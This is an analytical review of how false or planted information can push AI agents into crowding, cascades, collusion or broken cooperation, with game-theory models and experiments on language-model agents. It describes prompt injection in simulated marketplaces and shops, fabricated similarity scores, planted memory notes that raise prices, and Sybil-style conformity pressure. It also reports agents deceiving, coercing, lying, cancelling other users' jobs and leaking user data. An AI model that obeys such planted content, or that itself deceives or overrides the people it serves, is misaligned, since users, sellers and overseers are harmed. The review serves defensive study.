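The outsider wants the two agents to use different services. It promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast service, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast service is now the first agent's best choice whatever the second does, and the slow service is the second agent's best choice whatever the first does. They choose different services, so the outsider pays nothing.

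Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the cheapest way of bringing about an outcome $z$ costs

$$k(z) = \sum_{i} \max_{x_i}\bigl(U_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - U_i(z)\bigr),$$

where $U_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff, $x_i$ is any choice it could make, and $z_{-i}$ is what the others do in $z$. Each term is the most that one agent could gain by departing from $z$ alone. The sum is zero exactly when nobody can gain, so an outcome costs nothing if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium.

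A trusted outsider could therefore bring about either outcome of the stag hunt at no cost. It could protect the cafés' joint order by promising 4 to any café whose partner backs out. It could also wreck the order by promising 2 to any café that buys alone while the other commits, which would raise the payoff from buying alone to 5. Neither promise would ever have to be paid. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium, and securing it would cost 2.

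An outsider's promise to pay agents can produce cooperation even when no information about the other agent would, but only if the outsider can observe what the agents do and the agents trust it to pay. An anonymous author of web pages usually meets neither condition. If agents believed an empty promise, they would be acting on false information, because their real payoffs would not have changed.

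### Crowding onto one resource

Franklin and colleagues apply these ideas to attacks on groups of agents in *AI Agent Traps*, where they describe "adversarial mechanism design" as "purposefully structuring the information landscape to force agents into a destructive equilibrium". The label is slightly misleading because a mechanism designer normally sets the rules or the payments, while the attacker here changes only what agents observe, which is closer to information design. "Force" is also too strong, since the agents still choose.

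One of their mechanisms is the congestion trap, in which a signal sends many agents after the same limited resource. For example, suppose 100 agents each choose between two warehouses, and the wait in minutes at each equals the number of agents there. If they split evenly, everyone waits 50 minutes. Now a false report says that the first warehouse is empty. If a share $s$ of the agents believe it and go there, while the rest still split evenly, the average wait is

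$$50\,(1 + s^2) \text{ minutes}.$$

If a fifth of the agents believe the report, the average wait rises only to 52 minutes. If they all believe it, everyone waits 100 minutes.

The squared term explains why similar agents are a particular worry. Suppose each agent has a 30% chance of believing the report. If the agents judge it independently, about 30 of them will go to the wrong place, and the average wait will be just under 55 minutes. If they are exact copies that always decide the same way, there is a 30% chance that they all go there, and the expected wait is 65 minutes. The expected wait is longer, even though each agent is just as likely to believe the report, because the copies' mistakes don't cancel out.

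Franklin and colleagues expect agents to react alike because many share training data, goals or an underlying model. Korgul and colleagues' tests on web agents give this some support, because planted texts that worked on one model often worked on others. But those tests measured whether agents obeyed planted text, and false reports might transfer less well between models. Agents that share a model can still differ in their instructions, their histories and the randomness in how models choose words.

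Franklin and colleagues trace the idea to the game theorist Robert Rosenthal, who introduced congestion games in 1973. His main result is that every such game has an arrangement in which no agent gains by switching alone, and that agents can reach it by switching one at a time. If all 100 agents start at the first warehouse, they can move to the second one at a time until the queues are equal. If they all react at once, they may crowd the second warehouse instead. A false report does most harm when agents choose simultaneously and can't easily reverse their choices, as when they all sell the same stock.

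### Cascades

Crowding usually corrects itself in time, because a long queue gives agents a reason to leave. In a cascade, however, each agent's reaction gives the next one a stronger reason to do the same. A bank run, the classic case, resembles a stag hunt with many players. Keeping your money in the bank is safe only if most other depositors do too, and every withdrawal makes the rest more nervous.

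A simple model shows why small shocks usually fade and occasionally don't. Suppose each withdrawal prompts $R$ further withdrawals on average. One initial withdrawal then leads to an expected total of

$$1 + R + R^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-R}, \qquad R < 1.$$

The total is 2 if $R = 0.5$ and 10 if $R = 0.9$. At $R = 1$ the sum has no limit, and only running out of depositors is certain to stop the process. Franklin and colleagues argue that an attacker could start such a cascade with one fabricated financial report, without compromising every agent. That holds only if the system is already close to the tipping point. It is more likely to be close when the agents are similar, because a withdrawal that alarms one of them will probably alarm the others. Later agents don't need to see the false report, since they react to real withdrawals.

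### Signals that help agents coordinate

The third mechanism uses a correlation device, a signal that several parties see and can use to coordinate without talking to each other. Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. Without a signal, the two agents in the game with the fast and slow services can treat each other equally only by choosing at random. In equilibrium, each picks the fast service 80% of the time, they collide in 68% of cases, and each earns 3.6 on average.

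If both agents see the same coin toss, they can use it to take turns. On heads, the first takes the fast service and the second takes the slow one, and on tails they swap. They never choose the same service, and each earns 5 on average. Neither gains by deviating, because an agent whose turn it is to take the slow service gets 4, and would get only 3 by joining the other agent on the fast one. The coin has no connection with the services, and nobody has to enforce the arrangement.

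In general, let $\sigma(a)$ be the probability that a device recommends the combination of actions $a$. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent $i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} u_i(a_i, a_{-i})\,\sigma(a_i, a_{-i}) \;\geq\; \sum_{a_{-i}} u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\,\sigma(a_i, a_{-i}),$$

where $u_i$ is the agent's payoff and $a_{-i}$ stands for the others' actions. In words, an agent that hears its own recommendation can't expect to do better by ignoring it. Bergemann and Morris point out that this is the obedience condition again, for the case in which nobody is uncertain about the payoffs.

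Sellers could use a shared signal, such as a public index of consumer demand, to coordinate on high prices. In a single round, each seller gains by undercutting the other, but if they compete repeatedly, high and low prices can both be stable outcomes. Franklin and colleagues suggest that an attacker might tamper with a demand index to get sellers to raise prices together. They cite research by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which pricing algorithms learned to hold prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. Those algorithms were responding to each other's prices, however, so the research doesn't show that an outsider can make algorithms collude by planting a signal.

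More cooperation isn't always better. If the two agents in the stag hunt were sellers and "committing" meant keeping prices high, the extra 2 they earned together would come from their customers, who might lose more than that. A report that made the sellers trust each other less would then help the customers, though it would still be manipulation.

### Can an irrelevant signal really matter?

The coin toss affects behaviour although it has nothing to do with the services themselves. Cass and Shell (1983), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, asked whether a whole economy could respond to such a signal. They used "sunspots" to mean any random event that changes nobody's tastes or possessions. If everyone can trade in every market beforehand and agrees on how likely sunspots are, the sunspots have no effect, because people who dislike risk have no reason to let their consumption depend on something irrelevant.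 If people disagree about the probabilities, sunspots will matter. They can also matter when some people can't take part in every market, such as those born too late to insure themselves against the event.

Franklin and colleagues cite this work to support their argument about planted signals, but it supports only part of it, because the sunspots are random and nobody chooses them to benefit at others' expense. The conditions under which sunspots matter also vary between models. In the simple economy of *Correlated Equilibria and Sunspots* (1987), irrelevant randomness has an effect only if people observe it differently, so a signal that everyone saw perfectly would do nothing. A public signal that has no effect in a well-functioning market can still matter a great deal in a coordination game.

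### Which assumptions have to hold?

The café example assumes that both agents see the false report. If only the first agent sees it, that agent buys alone and saves 3, while the second still commits and saves nothing. The cafés then save 3 in total, compared with 6 when both agents believe the report. An attacker can therefore do damage by deceiving only one agent, but it needs a shared signal to move a group from one stable outcome to another or to set up collusion, because each agent must expect the others to respond to that signal.

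Correcting the false report may not be enough either. *On Information Design in Games* (Mathevet, Perego and Taneva) shows that information affects what people do partly through their beliefs about what others believe. The first café's agent might know that the report is false but think that the second agent believes it. It would then expect the second agent to buy alone, so it would buy alone too. The agents will trust each other again only when each knows that the other has seen the correction.

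The fall from 8 to 6 also depends on both agents initially believing there was a 20% chance of failure when there was none. If one partner in five actually backed out, an agent that committed would save 3.2 on average, and the false report would reduce that by only 0.2. The false report does the most harm when cooperation is more reliable than the agents realise.

Bergemann and Morris also assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs and revises them correctly, but agents built by different companies may start with different beliefs. *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (2026) studies this problem for an operator that recommends routes to travellers. A recommendation that is worth following given one traveller's beliefs may not be worth following given another's. Such differences make it harder for both well-meaning operators and attackers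 to steer a group precisely.

A further assumption is that when a game has several equilibria, the players settle on the one the designer prefers. Farhadi and Chli (2026) drop this assumption in *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* and study cautious agents, which cooperate only if they would benefit even under pessimistic beliefs about who else will cooperate. An agent invited to cooperate counts only on those invited before it. In their simulations of vaccination and technology adoption, the standard theory predicted better results than a designer could obtain from such agents. In the café example, a cautious agent invited first would refuse, because committing alone saves nothing. It would then be much easier to break up cooperation than to create it by changing information alone.

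Language models may depart from the theory in more basic ways. A model trained to be helpful might cooperate even when the numbers favour playing safe. It might also react to wording that a rational player would ignore, as some models did when Zhan and colleagues stated the same claim with more or less confidence. And its choices are partly random, so there may be no sharp threshold at 0.75. A common way of modelling such a player gives its chance of cooperating in the stag hunt as

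$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(4p-3)}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly it responds to payoffs. With $\beta = 20$, the fall in $p$ from 0.8 to 0.7 cuts the chance of cooperation from 98% to 2%, much as in the textbook version. With $\beta = 1$, it goes only from 55% to 45%. Game theory doesn't supply the value of $\beta$ for a language model, which has to come from experiments.

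## Do language-model agents shift between cooperation and competition in experiments?

Language models change how they treat each other when researchers change what the models read, and a single sentence is sometimes enough. Most of these experiments had no attacker, because the researchers varied the agents' instructions or information themselves. In a few, one agent tried to influence another. The clearest results on deliberate tampering with a whole group come from experiments on agents that aren't language models.

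### A similarity score

An agent may have a reason to cooperate with another if it thinks the two reason alike. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested this on nine language models with a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

Before choosing, a model read that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to the model's own, and that the other agent saw the same information. The researchers made up these percentages, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, rather than measuring actual similarity. When they left out any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

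| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From none to full, with a sharp switch by 60% to 80% similarity |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From none to full, over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From none to full |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Up to 70% at a score of 80%, then back down to zero |
| GPT-4o | Close to random throughout, with a slow rise |
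| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any score |

The theory of the previous section implies that no report about the other agent's intentions should matter in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. A similarity score is different because it suggests that the two choices are linked. Suppose both agents plan to cooperate, and let $b$ be the chance that if one changes its mind, the other does the same. An agent that switches to defecting then expects

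$$b \times 1 + (1-b) \times 3 = 3 - 2b$$

points, compared with 2 for cooperating. Cooperation is therefore the better choice when $b$ is above one half.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory lets an agent treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. Causal decision theory doesn't, because one agent's decision to cooperate doesn't cause the other to cooperate. GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning was causal even at 100% similarity, concluding that both agents would defect because both would see that defecting has a higher payoff.

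The models that cooperated seem to have done so out of self-interest. In their written reasoning, they regularly cited their own points and seldom the total for both players. They also responded to payoffs roughly as the formula predicts. When Kundu and colleagues gave each player 3 extra points whenever the other cooperated, the theoretical threshold fell from 50% to 20%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then reached nearly full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%.

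But calculation doesn't fully explain the models' choices. The researchers restated the same scores as percentages of difference, so that 80% similar became 20% different. Gemma then cooperated only when the difference was zero, Claude stopped cooperating, and Gemini hardly changed. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated in some cases when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

Gemini and Claude cooperated more as the score rose, even when the prompt said that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly didn't respond to the score, but when it was 100% they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. Kundu and colleagues conclude that a score can work as "a persuasive label" without being evidence of anything.

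The effect was weaker with three players. In a game where each could contribute to a common pool, DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time and Claude never cooperated, although Gemini still cooperated at high rates from 60% similarity. The researchers point out that if each of the other two players has a 50% chance of making the same choice, there is only a 25% chance that both will. That can't fully explain the result, because every contribution raises the payoff in this game. The threshold for cooperation is still 50% under their own theory, so the models cooperated less than it predicts.

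The stag hunt results matter more for an attacker who wants to break up cooperation. Most models cooperated at high rates in that game without any score, and low scores made them more cautious. With any score below 80%, Claude cooperated less often than with no score, but still at least half the time. A false low score could therefore have the same effect as the false report about unreliable cafés in the previous section. In the prisoner's dilemma, where these models defect anyway, a false score could only increase cooperation.

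Real similarity scores would often be high enough to matter. Kundu and colleagues calculated scores from the models' answers to standard test questions, and most fell between 62% and 99%. The exception was a set of very hard exam questions, on which the models agreed so rarely that they then defected almost every time and earned an average of 1.02 points. The models were evidently poor judges of their own similarity, because they rated it much higher when they judged it by reading each other's answers and reasoning. In that case they earned an average of 1.62 points.

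The study's ethics statement warns that someone could use fabricated scores to manipulate deployed agents. The experiment makes that plausible, but it put the score directly into the prompt, where there is little reason to doubt it. An agent might give the same number less weight if it found it on a stranger's web page. The researchers also took only ten samples for each decision, so Claude's peak of 70% could be seven choices out of ten. They mostly used each company's smaller, cheaper models, and larger ones may be more responsive. The study cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which linked greater capability to more favorable views of evidential decision theory.

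### Instructions that change prices

Ordinary instructions can also affect how hard agents compete. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. In one version of their market, each unit costs 1 to make, and the firm that charges $p_i$ sells

$$q_i = 100 \cdot \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

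units. Working through this formula shows that each round is a prisoner's dilemma. If the firms compete fully, each charges about 1.47 and earns about 22. If they price like a single monopolist, each charges about 1.92 and earns about 34. A firm that drops to 1.47 while its rival stays at 1.92 earns about 37 and leaves the rival with 12.

The agents, which ran on GPT-4, didn't know the formula. Each saw both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. They couldn't exchange messages. Both versions of the instructions told the agent to maximise long-run profit. One added that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more.

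In 21 runs of each version, both led to prices above the competitive level. The version that stressed profitability led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to total profits close to a monopolist's. Neither version mentioned cooperating with the rival. The difference probably came from emphasis, because agents with the profitability instructions also answered, when asked, that lower prices sell more.

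These instructions came from the agent's own side, so this isn't manipulation by a third party, but Fish and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer. They rewound the simulation to an early round, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its other notes, and let it set a price. It set substantially higher prices than it did without the change. Planted notes about undercutting lowered its prices.

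This is good evidence that text in an agent's memory can make it compete more or less fiercely. The outbreaks of planted text described earlier show that an outsider can sometimes get words into an assistant's memory, but the pricing experiment did not test that step because the researchers had full control of the notes. The experiment also used a model from 2023, though the latest version of the paper reports that the high prices persist with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and when the two firms use different pricing agents.

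Wording can also help agents protect a shared resource. In GovSim, a simpler game that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes, and the fish left at the end of each month double in number. From a full lake, the agents can safely catch 50 tonnes in total, or 10 each. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that large models such as GPT-4-turbo could keep the lake stocked for the full 12 months, while smaller ones failed unless prompted to consider what would happen if everyone did the same.

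That prompt also told the agents the largest catch the lake could sustain. It may have worked because the agents no longer had to calculate that limit, not because they became more willing to share. Curvo and colleagues ran each version only three times, with models that are now old. They also found that strong models could lead weaker ones in the same group towards similar behaviour, so one agent's conduct can affect the rest without any change to their prompts.

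### When one agent works on another

In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), Smith, Guo and colleagues told one agent to persuade, deceive or coerce a second, and compared the results with runs in which the first agent had no such instructions. In three of the five settings, the second agent reviewed a request that it had grounds to reject. Approvals rose by 31 percentage points when the first agent was told to deceive, 19 when it was told to persuade and 6 when it was told to coerce.

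Part of this increase may come from the first agent's extra attempts, since it could keep arguing after a rejection, whereas the comparison runs stopped at the reviewer's first decision. The three methods also overlapped in practice. The instructions to persuade forbade making things up, but 57% of the persuasion runs in the review settings contained a false claim.

In another setting, which comes closer to measuring cooperation, two agents had to agree on a meeting time for their users. When the first agent had instructions to negotiate fairly, it got its preferred time in only 2.7% of runs.

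| What the first agent had instructions to do | Got its preferred time | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

The coercion runs allowed fewer turns, which may have inflated their share of failed negotiations. Still, pressure clearly hurt both sides. Many negotiations under persuasion failed because the first agent, which was the pushy one, refused a compromise offered by the second, often Claude Sonnet 4.6. There is no sign that the second agent had become less willing to cooperate.

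The first agent was also an open participant, and its own instructions made it behave this way. A third party who alters a web page doesn't take part in the negotiation and can't adjust their story when the target objects. The study is more useful as evidence about what agents resist. When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time and usually explained that the threat had no bearing on the decision. False claims worked much better, so an agent that resists pressure well may still be easy to steer without commands.

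In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) describe a game in which twenty agents running on GPT-5 mini built up industry and military forces, raided their neighbours, and used up a shared biosphere. If the biosphere ran out, everyone lost. The researchers falsely told the agents that green production could restore it, and the agents also misled each other.

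The experiment can't directly test how a false belief affects cooperation, because every run with language models used the false description, leaving no truthful version for comparison. It does show what happened when the agents received other kinds of information.

When agents could announce whom they planned to attack, the biosphere ran out in 7% of runs, down from 40%. But attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per run, and the share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%. The announcements seem to have concentrated the fighting, which left fewer agents living on a healthier biosphere. Whether that counts as more cooperation depends on whether you judge it by the condition of the shared resource or by how many agents survive.

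About 44% of announcements didn't match what the agent did next, and this rose to 65% when the prompt explicitly permitted lying. Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch as a lie, though some agents may have changed their plans. At most 2% of announcements were promises of peace followed by an attack.

True information could also make the agents less careful. When the researchers told them how much of a large biosphere was left, 57% remained at the end, compared with 73% without that information. Apparently the agents used more because they saw that there was plenty. The paper's abstract claims the opposite, that the information reduced depletion. With only five runs per condition, both readings are quite uncertain.

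### Making a group see different things

Researchers were worried about attacks on cooperating agents before language-model agents became common. In a preliminary working draft, *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021) argued that methods that help agents learn to cooperate also create new vulnerabilities. For example, agents that learn to infer each other's private information depend on those inferences being right. When the researchers disturbed agents' beliefs during training in a small trading game, the agents learned the best strategy far less often than undisturbed agents, which almost always learned it within about 1,000 training rounds.

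Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked agents after training. These agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards and don't use language. The attacker made small changes to what each agent observed, so that members of a team saw the same scene differently. In a battle game, for instance, a team does best when everyone attacks the weakest enemy, which is hard if each member sees a different enemy as the weakest.

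The attacker didn't know the agents' programs, actions or rewards, but the attacks still reduced the teams' scores across much of a set of 22 tasks that included gathering food, moving warehouse shelves and fighting battles. The damage was especially severe when several agents had to act at the same moment to collect food. Teams that finished the food tasks often took much longer, up to 286% longer with the largest changes. One version of the attack, in which the attacker also couldn't see the agents' observations, did little better than random noise in several of the battles.

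This is the most direct evidence that an outsider can disrupt cooperation by changing what agents perceive. But the agents' training rewarded teamwork throughout, so the attack made them miscoordinate, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's terms, rather than compete. The attacker could also write directly into the agents' observations, which gave it far more control than a third party who can only post a review or edit a document.

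A group can also benefit when its agents see different things. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine language-model agents chose between two resources. A group could complete all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose the first resource and at least two chose the second. When each agent saw a different random number unrelated to the jobs, nine of 24 groups using one of the models completed all eight, because the agents' choices were better mixed. The numbers worked a little like the correlation devices of the previous section, but they helped because the agents did not share a signal.

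An attacker can also make a claim seem more widely supported without changing the facts, by using Sybil identities, which are many false identities that one actor runs to look like independent voices. Research on conformity suggests why they could push a group towards a wrong answer, as in the experiment that Franklin and colleagues cite. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reviews studies in which models yielded to their peers more often as the number of unanimous peers grew, and when those peers sounded confident. Wrong answers from peers also hurt the models' performance more than right answers helped it.

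*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduced a benchmark for conformity. According to the 2026 review, all eleven models tested conformed to some extent, though the larger ones were more independent. Group loyalty may add to the effect. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes a 1990 experiment in which people accepted an obviously wrong answer 32% of the time when group identity played no part, 58% when the answer came from their own group, and 8% when it came from an opposing group. The review cites evidence that group identity affects models too.

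These conformity tests mostly measure whether a model answers questions correctly, not whether it cooperates. But conformity could affect cooperation by changing what an agent believes, as in the café example. Twenty fake traders who all complain about the same partner could make an agent trust that partner less. A vote among agents would offer little protection if one actor controlled most of the votes.

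### From games to deployed agents

None of these experiments combines an outside manipulator, current language models and a measure of cooperation with a proper comparison group. Andam and colleagues included a manipulator and a comparison, but their agents weren't language models. Fish and colleagues planted notes and measured competition, but they used GPT-4, an older model, and had full access to its memory. The sustainability game used a more recent model and measured what happened to a shared resource, but it had no truthful runs for comparison. The editable constitution affected live agents, but it was a single episode, and nobody measured how well the agents cooperated before or after.

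Laboratory games also simplify the agents' situation. The players in a prisoner's dilemma see their payoffs as numbers, but a deployed purchasing agent has to work out what its partner could gain, may deal with the same partner again next week, and has a principal who can step in. In most of these games, the researchers put the altered information straight into the prompt, whereas an outsider's text has to reach the agent and influence it despite everything else it reads. Models may also behave differently if they realise they are being tested, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge they didn't control for this. These differences could make deployed agents harder or easier to steer than those in the games.

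The lack of a comparison group is a serious problem because agents often get in each other's way without any attacker. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one for each user, with a single agent that coordinated for everyone. The comparison used five recent models and 77 scenarios in which users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or a queue for software changes.

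Separate Claude Opus 5 agents that shared a computing budget and could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for one coordinator. Larger teams tended to stall, with only 10% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents ever taking any action in teams of sixteen, compared with 66% in teams of four. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, though Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced better results for the group than runs of the same scenario without it.

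In the group orders and bookings, at least one agent worked against another user's stated request in 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model. More than half of the Claude teams' runs also included a made-up claim about a person, according to a Claude model whose ratings the researchers didn't check against human judgments. Many requests failed because the message arrived too late. The agent that placed the order had usually been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it hadn't reached the agent's input in time.

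Small changes to the instructions also made a large difference in the clinic. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to act on information from other callers, and to finish booking before ending a call. The Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

An experiment on manipulation therefore needs runs with the same agents and no tampering, or researchers may blame an attacker for ordinary confusion. Similarly, if a company finds its deployed agents cancelling each other's jobs and inventing excuses, it can't conclude from the logs alone that an outsider caused this. It would also have to find the altered content and show that it changed the agents' behavior.

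## What have experiments with markets of AI agents found?

Researchers can test whether manipulated content changes a market by running the same market twice, once with honest listings and once with manipulated ones. Several groups have done this, or something close to it, in simulated agentic markets, where AI agents search, negotiate, buy or sell for their principals. Unlike most of the laboratory games, these simulations include sellers who can lose a customer to a rival.

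### Microsoft's restaurant market

In October 2025, Microsoft released a simulated market in which agents act for both customers and businesses. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) ran it with 33 customers and 99 businesses, and again with 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. Customers' agents could search for businesses, ask them questions and pay, while businesses' agents could answer and make offers. At the start, the customers' agents didn't know which businesses could meet their needs, or at what price.

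The researchers used a simple formula to measure how well a customer did. Customer $i$'s utility from purchase $j$, in dollars, is

$$U_{ij} = V_i \times F_{ij} - P_j.$$

Here $V_i$ is the value to the customer of getting everything they asked for, set at twice the average price of the items they wanted. $P_j$ is the price, and the fit $F_{ij}$ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise.

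One sample customer wants a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Suppose the dish costs $11 on average, so $V_i$ is 22. A restaurant that has both amenities and charges $12 gives a utility of $22 \times 1 - 12 = 10$. One that charges $9 but has no outdoor seating gives $22 \times 0 - 9 = -9$. The cheaper meal is the worse purchase, and the agent can avoid it only by asking about the seating. The formula assigns no value to a meal without outdoor seating, although most people would still get some enjoyment from it.

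When the search tool returned only the three best matches, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible combined outcome for customers. Customers did worse when the agents had to write their own searches and choose from pages of results. Even then, the stronger models did better than a buyer that always picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and never checks the amenities.

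Longer lists of results led agents to make worse purchases. When the list grew from 3 businesses to 100, total utility fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses was not associated with better purchases.

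### Manipulative listings

Bansal and colleagues then let businesses put manipulative text in their own descriptions and compared the results with those for honest descriptions. They tried four types of tactic:

- False credentials, such as awards and official certificates that the business doesn't hold.
- Invented popularity, such as made-up rankings, customer numbers and reviews.
- Fear about rivals, in the form of warnings that it is unsafe to buy elsewhere.
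- Prompt injection, with a basic version that posed as a system instruction to choose this business, and a stronger version that posed as an emergency alert against its competitors.

The injections gave the agents orders, while the other tactics are cases of steering without commands.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted too, and manipulative businesses typically received fewer than 1 of 3 possible payments. In the restaurant market, however, the stronger prompt injection won an average of 1.6 payments from Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the manipulative business when it used prompt injection. The two small models also paid more to businesses with false credentials or invented popularity. Qwen3-14B looks safe in the results only because it rarely managed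 to pay anyone.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures are a poor guide to the agents people might use today, but the weakness remains. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reported in November that nine models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. Only Claude Opus never did. A fake bargain isn't one of Microsoft's four tactics, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. In both tests, though, a Claude model resisted tricks that fooled other models of the same period.

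### The first offer wins

Every model in Microsoft's market also tended to accept whichever offer arrived first, a weakness that can be exploited without making a false statement. First offers won between 60% and 100% of the time, while third offers almost never won. Bansal and colleagues put the first offer's advantage at 10- to 30-fold.

Some results fall outside that range. GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a 4.5-fold advantage. At the other extreme, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions, so the ratio has no finite value. Sonnet 4.5, the best model at ignoring lies, was therefore one of the worst at waiting for a second offer.

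The order of the search results had much less effect on the stronger models, which chose about equally among three identical businesses regardless of position. But Qwen3-4B picked the last of the three in 57.1% of restaurant searches and 66.7% of contractor searches.

A buyer loses nothing by taking the first of several equal offers, so the bias matters only when a better offer comes later. Suppose three restaurants suit the customer who wants flautas, and charge $10, $12 and $14. An agent that compares them pays $10, for a utility of 12. If the replies arrive in random order and the agent takes the first, it pays $12 on average, for an average utility of 10. If the $14 restaurant has the fastest software and always replies first, the agent always pays $14, for a utility of 8. In such a market, a restaurant may earn more by replying faster than by cutting its prices.

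Bansal and colleagues suspect that this bias also helps explain why agents do worse with longer lists, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer early. The extra text in the agent's input may also have confused it.

A seller that exploits the bias by answering quickly isn't clearly manipulating anyone, since a quick reply is useful to the buyer. A filter for suspicious text wouldn't catch this behavior. The platform could require agents to wait for several offers, but that would protect them only on platforms with such a rule.

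Later studies suggest that the problem goes beyond the models that Microsoft tested. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), frontier models negotiated prices with copies of themselves, and the opening proposal strongly influenced the final price. The study put both prices on a common scale,

$$\tilde{p} = \frac{p - v_s}{v_b - v_s},$$

where $v_s$ is the item's value to the seller and $v_b$ its value to the buyer. A price of 0 on this scale gives the buyer all the gains from the trade, and a price of 1 gives them all to the seller. This is anchoring within one negotiation, which is related to a preference for the first seller but not the same thing. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of what booking agents prefer, treats the first-offer effect as a hurdle that a model must clear before anyone can measure its preferences. That makes sense, because an agent that takes whatever comes first reveals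 nothing about what it values.

### Who loses when an agent is hijacked?

Microsoft's test counted payments to the manipulator. StakeBench, the mock online shop from June 2026 described earlier, also sorts attacks by victim. Wang and colleagues ran each of its 264 cases three times on four combinations of agent software and model, for 3,168 attacked runs. In 156 cases the attacker planted content in the shop, and in the other 108 the user's own request was altered. The table covers only the cases with planted content.

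| Agent software and model | Attack succeeded | User's task suffered | Erratic behaviour, such as loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser with GPT-5 | 41.67% | 22.86% | 3.85% |
| NanoBrowser with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% | 36.97% | 9.83% |
| BrowserUse with GPT-5 | 52.99% | 19.23% | 4.91% |
| BrowserUse with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% | 45.30% | 28.85% |

Switching the model from GPT-5 to Gemini raised the attack success rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by less than one point in BrowserUse. A company therefore can't judge how safe a shopping agent is by testing only its model.

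The results also depended on whom the attack was meant to harm. These figures average the two models:

| Victim | Attack succeeded (NanoBrowser / BrowserUse) | User's task suffered (NanoBrowser / BrowserUse) |
|---|---|---|
| User | 49.54% / 50.46% | 18.52% / 18.75% |
| Seller | 59.95% / 56.71% | 34.95% / 38.66% |
| Platform | 48.21% / 46.13% | 34.57% / 35.42% |

Most attacks in the platform row also appear in other rows. When an agent obeys a fake notice from the shop and leaks the user's address, Wang and colleagues record harm to both the user and the shop, because the attacker used the shop's authority. Only the attacks that trap an agent in a loop target the platform alone.

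The table doesn't say directly how often an attack succeeded while the user's task still went well, but it sets a minimum. Even if every disrupted task belonged to a successful attack, the share of runs with a successful attack and an intact task would be at least

$$49.54\% - 18.52\% \approx 31\%$$

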